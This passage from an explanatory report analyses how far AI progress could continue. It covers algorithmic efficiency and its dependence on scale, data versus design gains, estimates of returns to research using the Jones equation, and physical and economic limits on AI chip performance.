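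An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper takes this to an extreme in the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, all in suitable units. As long as A is smaller than T, capability is A × T, and better algorithms and more compute both help. Once A is larger than T, capability is T × T, and better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Suppose a developer is in this second situation and its compute grows fivefold a year. Capability then grows 25-fold. Someone who divides out the compute would see efficiency growing fivefold a year and might credit the developer's researchers, although they could have spent the year on holiday. If compute stops growing, the measured efficiency gains stop at once.

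Nobody thinks the real relationship is this strict. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the Transformer's advantage grows as compute to the power of 0.39, whereas efficiency in the formula can grow in full proportion to compute. But the effect is still large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from the earlier version of their paper to estimate how much efficiency would have risen if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain would have been only 155-fold, compared with 21,400-fold as compute actually grew, or about half as many doublings. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which developers can't repeat.

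This may understate how much scale matters. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold gain at any scale from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought cites later research that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains in large models, and the gains were still rising with compute.

A good reply is that researchers looked for methods that would work well in larger runs because they knew compute was growing. If compute had been fixed, they would have looked for other methods and might have found them. DeepSeek's experience offers some support for this. US export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. But as Josephson points out, the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. Ho asks why nobody has already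 found large improvements that work at any scale, if they exist. Many researchers have had only small computers, which would have given them a strong reason to look.

The reply weakens the case for extending past rates into a future with fixed compute. Forethought argues that the error could go in either direction. Each new scale may reveal improvements that nobody could have noticed before, and there may be more of them at 10²⁷ FLOP than at 10¹⁸. If compute stalled, researchers would then have more methods left to discover than the past suggests, but less compute for experiments.

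### How much comes from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that most of the gain forecasters credit to better algorithms came from better data. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, although he considers their design and training setup practically identical. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on unsorted web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions that its developer produced for training. Developers also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and two of the companies that organise this work, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

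Millidge admits this evidence is thin, calling it "theoretically just vibes". He proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more. Patel and Han ran a similar test a year later. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model design and one public collection of text. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

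If the gains from better designs and better data were independent, together they would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 44. The combined gain is 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years, so newer designs added little to what the newest data had already achieved. Patel and Han see the two gains as mostly independent, because adding separate effects for design and data explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the effects on scores can add up without the compute savings multiplying.

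The result may not hold for the largest models. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb poor text without much harm. Forethought cites research suggesting that with enough compute, developers do best not to filter their data at all. Better designs, by contrast, matter more at larger scales. Patel and Han think the main value of these designs was in making large runs possible, which an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure. The text collections in their study are also mostly selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive again can bring only limited gains. The study leaves out artificial data and paid expert work, the two sources that matter most to Millidge's argument.

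How much AI would keep improving if compute stalled depends partly on whether the gains come from better data or better algorithms. Training compute for the best models hardly grew in the year before Ho's essay, yet they kept improving, and he thinks better data explain this more easily than improvements that depend on scale do. Progress from data could therefore continue for some time even if compute stayed fixed. But it may be narrow, because test scores rise faster than general ability if developers buy data that closely resemble the tests. Millidge saw the need for so much expert work as a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat later, since a system that learned as people do would not need it.

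Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also doubts that gains have been steadily exponential. He notes that three often-quoted estimates all have the required compute halving every six to eight months, then breaks progress down by source. Apart from the Transformer itself, he credits changes to the core learning method with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 1.3-fold a year over eight years. Patel and Han's experiments give a similar gain from better designs, 1.24-fold a year. Outside the occasional breakthrough, algorithms in the narrow sense seem to have improved slowly, and the faster rates in the table seem to come more from data, post-training and scale.

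### A check against the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough way to test these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 points for each natural-log unit of compute. In other words, a model gains 6.5 points when its training compute grows 2.7-fold, or 4.5 points for each doubling. The best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. If better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on the score, effective compute must have grown by a factor of

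e^(14/6.5) ≈ 8.6 a year.

If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow 15-fold, and the index should have risen by about 17.6 points a year. If efficiency grew tenfold instead, effective compute would grow 50-fold, and the index should have risen by 25 points a year. Taken at face value, the index's actual rise is consistent with efficiency growing only 1.7-fold a year.

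That assumes the best models followed the fivefold trend in compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, compute for most of them grew at most about 1.5-fold a year. If that slower pace continued, efficiency must have grown nearly sixfold a year to explain the same rise in the index. The check can't separate compute from efficiency unless developers publish how much compute they used.

The slope is also uncertain. It comes from Epoch AI's research on older models, for which compute figures are available, and the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rests on the same 12 Llama models as before. If the slope were 5.2 instead of 6.5, 14 points a year would match 15-fold growth. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the calculation works only if algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict. Reasoning models complicate the calculation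 further because some of their gains come from using more inference compute, which does not count as training compute. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. At a slope of 6.5, that means their effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, less than the fivefold trend for compute alone.

We therefore can't tell from the index whether efficiency grows twofold or fivefold a year. Tenfold growth in efficiency on top of fivefold growth in compute is harder to reconcile with the index, because the slope would then have to be 3.6, little more than half the estimate.

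## Does AI research yield less as it advances?

Algorithmic efficiency may have grown at a fairly steady rate for years, but the research behind it has grown too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites figures that put OpenAI's staff growth at about 2.3-fold a year after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. At that rate, the company has 12 times as many employees in the fourth year as in the first. If efficiency triples every year, it follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart, even though each employee contributes only a twelfth as much to the fourth tripling as to the first. Exponential growth in research input can hide diminishing returns for as long as it lasts. How far progress would slow afterwards depends on how steeply the returns diminish.

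### The Jones equation

Economists have a standard equation for this problem. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy, and others have since applied it to single technologies, including AI software. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research input, meaning the people, experimental compute and AI labour that go into research, then

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β).

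The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. The full equation also has a constant, which only sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same ideas.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a proportional growth rate:

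growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β.

If research input stays the same, each doubling of efficiency divides its growth rate by 2^β, or about 1.41 if β is 0.5. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between network size and data (the Chinchilla rebalancing).

On a steady path, efficiency grows at a constant rate. The right side of the equation must then be constant as well, which is possible only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast. With growth measured in doublings per year, R^λ grows at λ times the rate of R, and A^β at β times the rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

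growth of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of research input.

Progress also tends to return to this path. If efficiency grows faster than the formula allows, A^β outpaces R^λ and growth slows. If efficiency grows more slowly, growth picks up.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If r is 1, doubling the input doubles efficiency. If r is 2, it quadruples efficiency. If r is 0.5, it raises efficiency only 1.41-fold, and doubling efficiency takes four times the input. The threshold r = 1 matters most once AI systems do the research, because more efficient AI then also means more research input.

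Returns can diminish even when r is above 1. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. If r is 1, it takes twice as much, and if r is 0.5, it takes four times as much.

These figures refer to cumulative research input, meaning all the input so far. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation and show that A^β rises in proportion to the sum of R^λ over time. When research input grows exponentially, the cumulative total grows at the same rate as the yearly input, so r is the same for both. The distinction can matter when input is flat. A team of fixed size can double its cumulative input by working for longer, which doesn't add to duplication. In the long run, each such doubling yields 1/β doublings of efficiency, which is more than λ/β if λ is below 1.

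### When research input grows more slowly

If r is 1 and research input has been growing threefold a year for a long time, efficiency also grows threefold a year. Suppose hiring and the growth of experimental compute then slow down, so that research input grows only 1.5-fold a year. Efficiency growth must eventually fall to 1.5-fold as well, but it does so gradually. The table shows how much efficiency grows in each year after the slowdown. The last column covers the case in which research input stops growing.

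| Year after the slowdown | Input grows 1.5×, λ = β = 0.5 | Input grows 1.5×, λ = β = 1 | Input stops growing, λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6× | 2.4× | 2.4× |
| 2 | 2.1× | 1.9× | 1.8× |
| 3 | 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.6× |
| 4 | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| 5 | 1.7× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| 10 | 1.6× | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| Total gain over the first five years | 33× | 19× | 14× |

Without the slowdown, efficiency would have grown 243-fold in five years. With λ and β at 0.5, it grows 33-fold, which is far less but still much more than the 7.6-fold gain from growing 1.5-fold a year. Most of the slowdown comes in the first two or three years, and the rest takes a decade. Progress continues even when research input stops growing, but it is no longer exponential.

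The first two columns have the same r and therefore approach the same growth rate, but growth falls faster when β is larger. Forecasting how soon a slowdown in research would affect AI progress therefore requires β as well as r. But β is much harder to estimate, because when research input and efficiency both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of the two exponents. In Bloom and colleagues' data on US productivity, Erdil and colleagues found that 67 yearly observations contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would.

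### How researchers estimate r

Estimating r requires records of both efficiency and the research behind it. Computer chess has the best records of both. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how many points each update adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. They also know how much the rating rises with more computing time, so they can calculate that a gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling that time. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day on Fishtest, the platform where they try out proposed changes.

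The estimate of r from 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024 is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a range of about 0.53 to 1.12, which includes 1. The estimates of λ and β are 0.39 and 0.48, so the first column of the table is a fair guide to how a program like Stockfish would respond to a slowdown.

Simply dividing the growth of Stockfish's efficiency, 55% a year, by the growth in the number of tests, 23% a year, gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate. That division uses the steady-path formula, which can mislead when research input has not been growing steadily. In the first year of the slowdown above, it gives an r of 2.3, although the true value is 1. After five years it still gives 1.3. When research input accelerates, the result is too low instead, because efficiency takes time to catch up. That could matter for estimates based on the hiring boom after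 ChatGPT.

The chess data also provide some evidence that more research causes faster progress. A model in which the number of tests had no effect fitted the data significantly worse than one in which it did. But chess developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this. In the US productivity data, the same comparison was inconclusive.

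For other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They counted the authors who published in each field and used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it to those that fit the data. The starting range for r was 0.03 to 37, and a single data point per field narrowed it a great deal.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same approach in 2025 but counted papers rather than authors, and they added language models. Tadepalli instead divided the growth of efficiency by the growth of laboratory staff.

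| Source | Field | Research input | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
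| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, and most of the ranges include 1, but the quality of the data varies a lot. The highest figure, for SAT solvers, rests on a remark in a research paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance to get a growth rate. For computer vision, simple division gives 1.45, close to their estimate of 1.44, so the more complex method mainly added a range. Simple division could be as far off for vision as it was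 for chess, which would make the true value about 0.5. There is no particular reason to think it is, but one average growth rate isn't enough to rule it out. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to the chess estimate because the chess data are the best.

The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. For Stockfish, they measure the computing time it needs to play; for vision, the compute needed for training; and for reinforcement learning, the amount of practice a system needs. Returns could be high for one of these and low for another.

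The most optimistic well-known range is 1 to 4, from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They started from the earlier results for chess, vision and the other fields, then added a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The efficiency of algorithms had improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates had grown about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4. This estimate isn't very convincing, because few programmers work on new algorithms. Eth and Davidson also advise treating it with great caution.

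They also argued that the usual data miss some progress, because better post-training multiplies the gains from better pre-training, and new abilities matter even when they don't save compute. They thought each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two. The argument is reasonable, but the size of the adjustments is a matter of judgment. If an estimate of efficiency growth already includes post-training, as Ho's tenfold figure does, raising r for the same reason would count post-training twice.

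### What the measures of research leave out

Counting the people and papers in a field or company leaves out the outside research it relies on. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work on computer vision, and OpenAI has drawn on academic research. Other industries have the same problem. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their work on returns to research, but dropped the idea because they couldn't count all the research on generators, bulbs and LEDs that contributed to the fall.

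Leaving out research done outside the leading laboratories probably makes r look too low. Academic research has most likely grown more slowly than research at those laboratories, so including it would lower the measured growth of research input, and the same efficiency gains would then come from fewer doublings of input. But academics can rarely test their ideas in very large training runs. If many of those ideas fail at that scale, outside research contributes less than its volume suggests.

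Leaving out experimental compute has the opposite effect. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate for language models, based on OpenAI's resources since late 2022. Its spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. They gave compute a weight of about two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, on the theory that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. On these numbers, research input grew 3.2-fold a year. They assumed that efficiency grew about threefold, which gives an r of about 0.95.

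With staff as the only input, the same calculation gives 1.3, and their estimate based on papers was 1.89. Measuring research by staff and compute instead of papers therefore halves the value for language models. The weight given to compute matters less. If it is 59% instead of two thirds, r is 0.99, and if it is 75%, r is 0.93.

A fixed weight may be the wrong way to combine researchers and compute, though. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far AI laboratories can replace researchers with compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the laboratories could do so fairly easily, but when they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, they found the opposite. If researchers and compute are hard to substitute for each other, the scarcer one limits the pace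 of research, and no average of their growth rates describes research input well for long.

The estimates leave out AI labour as well. This mattered little in the years they cover, when AI did only a small share of the research. But METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI. Anyone who estimates r from staff numbers in 2026 will therefore credit the AI's work to people and overstate the returns.

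### Uncertain efficiency makes r uncertain

Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more than measures of research input. Assuming OpenAI's research input grew 3.2-fold a year, r is 0.6 if efficiency grew twofold a year and 2 if it grew tenfold. Most of the evidence on efficiency growth falls between these two rates, so it doesn't show whether returns to AI research are poor or excellent.

Tadepalli's calculation has the same difficulty. His 1.07 combines four estimates of efficiency growth with staff growth of about 2.4-fold a year. One estimate is based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. It implies that the compute needed fell 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.36. The estimates for pre-training and for computer vision give 1.15 and 1.07. The fourth uses only the gains that an earlier version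 of Gundlach and colleagues' paper found to be independent of scale. These were 9% a year, which would put r at 0.1.

That last value understates what research contributed. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but researchers still had to invent it, and a calculation that gives them no credit for it leaves out their most important discovery. Crediting them with the whole gain is too generous, because much of it appeared only as developers trained larger models. The right figure is somewhere in between, and there is no agreed way to divide the credit.

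The periods don't match either. Tadepalli measures staff growth mainly since late 2022, whereas his estimate of pre-training efficiency starts in 2012 and his price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. If efficiency grew faster after 2022 than before, averaging over the longer period makes the estimate of r too low.

### Whether r will stay the same

Even a good estimate of r would describe only the past. Eth and Davidson point out that r must eventually fall, because there is presumably a limit to what software can achieve on a given amount of hardware. At that limit, more research could not improve the software, so r would be zero. They see no reason to think the limit is close. They expect the first AI systems able to do all AI research to need orders of magnitude more computation for training than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which leaves a lot of room for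 more efficient ways of learning.

A more immediate concern is that returns might diminish more steeply with fixed hardware than past data suggest. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. Larger training runs may also keep bringing new improvements within reach. Eth and Davidson reduce their range from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 for a world in which hardware stops growing. The size of that reduction is again a judgment, but the lower range is safer for forecasts in which compute growth slows sharply.

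Returns can also improve for a while. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The statistical model treats such jumps as luck, but an AI field that finds a new approach might again have many easy gains to make.

The equation itself may fail when research input grows much faster than it has in the past. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but AI labour could multiply research input by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

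### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and they propose experiments instead, including one to measure how much progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han have since run a small version of that experiment, in which newer model designs brought a gain of only 1.24-fold a year. Compared with staff growth of 2.3-fold, that would imply an r of about 0.25 for algorithms in the narrow sense, although the periods differ and the models were small. This estimate wouldn't settle r for research as a whole, because researchers and AI systems can also work on improving the training data.

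Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. This would separate the effect of compute from the effect of talent, which is hard to do with ordinary data because the best-funded laboratories can also hire the best people.

Ho and Whitfill also want to test how often improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they usually do, researchers can run their experiments with much less compute. But testing this at the scale of the leading models requires training runs that only a few companies can afford.

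*An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic about experiments in the next year or two. AI models probably won't be able to do all of AI research by then, so their returns would diminish in any experiment, even if the returns of later, more capable systems would not. This is a good objection to trials that use today's AI models as researchers, but it applies much less to the experiments on data, compute budgets and scale. Those would help show how much efficiency growth would fall if hiring or the growth of experimental compute slowed while people still led the research.

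## How much further can chip research go?

Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, measured in doublings, and are the only source of that growth that doesn't require a larger budget. The semiconductor industry also has the best-known record of how much research it takes to sustain exponential progress. By that record, chip research has had much higher returns than most estimates suggest for AI software research. But most of the speed gains in AI chips came from methods that designers can't repeat many more times.

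### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

Moore's law originally referred to the number of transistors, or tiny switches, that manufacturers fit on a chip. This number has doubled about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In a 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment, then dividing it by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, although the spending also covered equipment and materials. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors.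 Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. The growth rate of transistor counts stayed constant over that period, so research productivity, defined as the growth rate per researcher, fell 18-fold.

The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which spending one counts. Across the whole industry, research effort rose 8-fold by the narrowest measure and 26-fold by the broadest. Intel's research grew 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's R&D in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the rise of one company. If the data missed more research in the early years than later, the true fall would be smaller. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by including early firms that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild.

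Density doubled every two years and research effort about every ten, so each doubling of effort came with five doublings of density. Written with growth rates,

r = 35% / 7% = 5.

The 35% is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to 41% from one year to the next. The narrowest measure of effort gives an r of 7.3 and the broadest 4.6. Density grew steadily for four decades, so dividing one growth rate by the other is safer here than it was for Stockfish, where it was misleading.

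An r of 5 is consistent with an 18-fold fall in research productivity. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), an r of 5 means that β is 0.2, so each doubling of density takes 15% more researchers than the one before (2^0.2 is 1.15). Over the 21.5 doublings in 43 years, that compounds to about a 20-fold increase. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4, which gives an r of only 0.3. Productivity in chip research fell so far mainly because demand for better chips kept drawing in more researchers, who used up ideas faster.

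Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft, questions whether the decline is surprising, since a doubling now adds millions of times more transistors than in 1970. Productivity did rise in absolute terms. Density grew about 3-million-fold with 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher added about 160,000 times as many transistors. But percentage growth is a more useful measure for AI, because capability follows the logarithm of compute.

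Despite the high r, chip progress did not accelerate, because faster computers helped engineers design the next generation of chips but did not replace them. The number of engineers and their budgets grew about 7% a year, so density grew at five times that rate.

A low β also means that progress slows more gradually when research stops growing. The Jones equation implies that if chip research had stopped growing in 2014, the growth rate of transistor density would have taken about 14 years to halve. With the values used earlier for software (λ = β = 0.5, and efficiency tripling every year), halving would take about two years. However, the equation does not include physical limits, which matter more for transistors than for software.

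### Where the speed of AI chips came from

Transistor density explains only a small part of the recent gains in AI chips. According to Nvidia slides published by the National Academies, the speed at which a single chip runs AI models increased 5,000-fold over 12 years, and five factors account for the increase.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers with fewer bits | 32× | 5.0 | Nearly used up |
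| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | 3.6 | Perhaps tenfold at most |
| Smaller transistors | 3× | 1.6 | Continues slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 1.0 | Works only for some models |
| Larger chips | 2× | 1.0 | Repeatable, at a cost |

Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) attributes only a 2.5-fold gain in ten years to smaller transistors. In Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, William Dally, the company's head of research, contrasts this with the situation a generation ago, when engineers could rely on transistors becoming smaller and faster. Nvidia's split between smaller transistors and other sources of improvement is partly arbitrary, since smaller transistors also made room for specialised circuits.

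The largest gain came from using less precise numbers. Nvidia's chips went from 32-bit arithmetic to 4-bit. The circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so an eightfold cut in bits can bring more than an eightfold gain in speed. Only two halvings remain before a number has a single bit, and each one reduces accuracy. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) consider it implausible that bit lengths can keep falling. They therefore reject "Huang's law", Nvidia's claim of a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, as a guide to the future. That claim implies growth of 138% a year, whereas they found that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year across 102 Nvidia chips released since 2007.

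Specialised instructions are the next largest source. In 2017, Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. The first version carried out 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle, while an ordinary core does one of each. This saves circuitry because many operations share the same control circuits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that an H100 still has roughly ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. Some of the extra transistors are indispensable, so further specialisation should bring less than a tenfold gain.

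Nvidia has also taken chip space from 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific work needs and AI does not. The 64-bit speed of its best chips has fallen since 2022. Designers can take that space only once.

Skipping zeros helps only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Larger chips are faster but don't necessarily make computation cheaper. Nvidia's designs have often approached the largest area that manufacturing equipment can print, so Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon with a fast link. Future chips could join more pieces, but they would use more silicon and power.

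Shrinking transistors has no such sharp end, but the expected gains are modest. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates falls from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank equally in both directions, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area, compared with 180 times as many after fifteen years of Moore's law. Manufacturers could also stack transistors in layers. Even so, the r of 5 measured up to 2014 is probably too optimistic for this part of chip research today.

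Nvidia's split leaves out memory, which often limits a chip in practice because the chip can't compute faster than its data arrive. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which memory delivers data doubles only every 3.4 years, compared with 1.4 years for 16-bit speed. The biggest step came in 2016, when Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory and more than doubled the rate. Later improvements have been expensive. Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown about 8% a year, compared with 41% for 16-bit speed per dollar. Chips' performance on tasks that depend mainly on memory, including much of the work of running large models, has therefore improved far less than their peak speed.

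### Price-performance moves with each generation

Epoch AI's price-performance series, which grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, is a better basis for forecasts than Nvidia's 5,000-fold figure. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. A developer who switches to shorter numbers gains more than the series shows, but can do so only a few times.

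Almost all of the growth comes from buyers switching to new chips. In Epoch AI's data, an H100 bought at the end of 2025 offered 25% more performance per dollar than one bought at the start of 2023, and only because its inflation-adjusted price had fallen. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, offered about 1.8 and 2.3 times as much as the H100 did in late 2025. The switch took about a year. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $20 billion on the H100 and the closely related H200, and $8 billion on the GB200. A year later, they spent $0.6 billion on the older chips and $48 billion on the two Blackwell models, which was almost 80% of the spending Epoch AI tracked.

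Over longer periods the bursts average out. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, that is also growth of 49% a year.

Prices also reflect profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. If competition reduced that margin, compute would become cheaper without better chips, but this too would be a one-time gain.

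### The physical limit on energy per operation

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and physics sets a minimum. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor working at that minimum would make too many errors, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times more energy. They calculate the total as

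energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²).

The first part covers the transistors and the second covers the wires between them. A wire takes up electric charge whenever its signal changes, then loses the energy as heat. This probably accounts for most of the energy chips use today. Halving the voltage would cut this loss to a quarter, but at very low voltages transistors leak current and become unreliable. Ho and colleagues allow for voltages between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They expect little improvement in the wires' capacitance per metre, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

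They draw values at random from a plausible range for each quantity and arrive at a limit of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which means the H100's energy efficiency is a factor of 207 below the limit. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in each direction, so the remaining gain could be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

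If energy efficiency keeps growing at the rate Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, a 207-fold gain, counted from the H100's release in 2022, would be used up by about 2038. A 40-fold gain would last until 2033 and a 1,000-fold gain until the early 2040s.

Recent progress seems slower than that. Based on the specifications given by Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, performs about 1.45 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, a gain of 13% a year. In 4-bit operations, which need no conversion, the B300 would still have to be about 370 times as efficient to reach the physical limit. These figures use peak speed and rated power, and a chip's speed and power in use can differ. Still, they suggest engineering difficulties are slowing efficiency gains well before chips reach the physical limit.

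The energy limit also restricts how cheap compute can become. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and uses $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips were free but used as much power as they do now, a dollar would buy 11 times as much computation. If they also reached the energy limit, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much, and only cheaper electricity could raise that further. If price-performance improved by 49% a year, it would reach that level in 19 years.

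These estimates apply to current kinds of chips. Reversible computing, which recovers energy that ordinary chips lose as heat, could go beyond the limit, and optical links or chips that compute inside their memory might too. None of these has replaced ordinary chips for training large models, so a forecast that relies on them is much less certain than one that extends past trends.

### Why better chips arrive late

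Chip research affects AI only after a long delay. In 2012, AlexNet showed what graphics chips could do for neural networks, but Nvidia did not add 16-bit arithmetic to its hardware until 2016 and Tensor Cores until 2017. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD added similar circuits in 2020 and Intel in 2022. Nvidia has released a new generation roughly every two years, so an idea that comes too late for one design has to wait for the next.

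AI might shorten the design stage. Google reported in 2021 that a learning system could arrange the main blocks of circuitry on a chip in under six hours, a task that took engineers months. Google has since used the system for several generations of its TPUs. Outside researchers who tried to reproduce the method found that conventional software did as well or better, and Google objected that they hadn't trained the system properly. Even if Google is right, layout is only one stage of chip design, and engineers also have to check the design and test the manufactured chip.

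Faster design would do little to speed up the arrival of smaller transistors, which need new manufacturing equipment and often new factories that take years to build. Buyers then need data centres to house the chips. Epoch AI estimates that one with a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, although a developer can start construction before the chips are ready.

Finally, new chips have little effect until they make up a large share of the installed stock. At present this happens quickly because sales are growing fast. About two thirds of the capacity that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 was less than a year old. If chips last five years, as Ho and colleagues assume, and sales of capacity keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the newest year's chips make up 61% of the stock. If spending levels off and sales grow only as fast as price-performance, that share falls to 38%. A slowdown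 in spending would therefore also delay the benefits of better chips.

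## How long can spending on compute keep rising?

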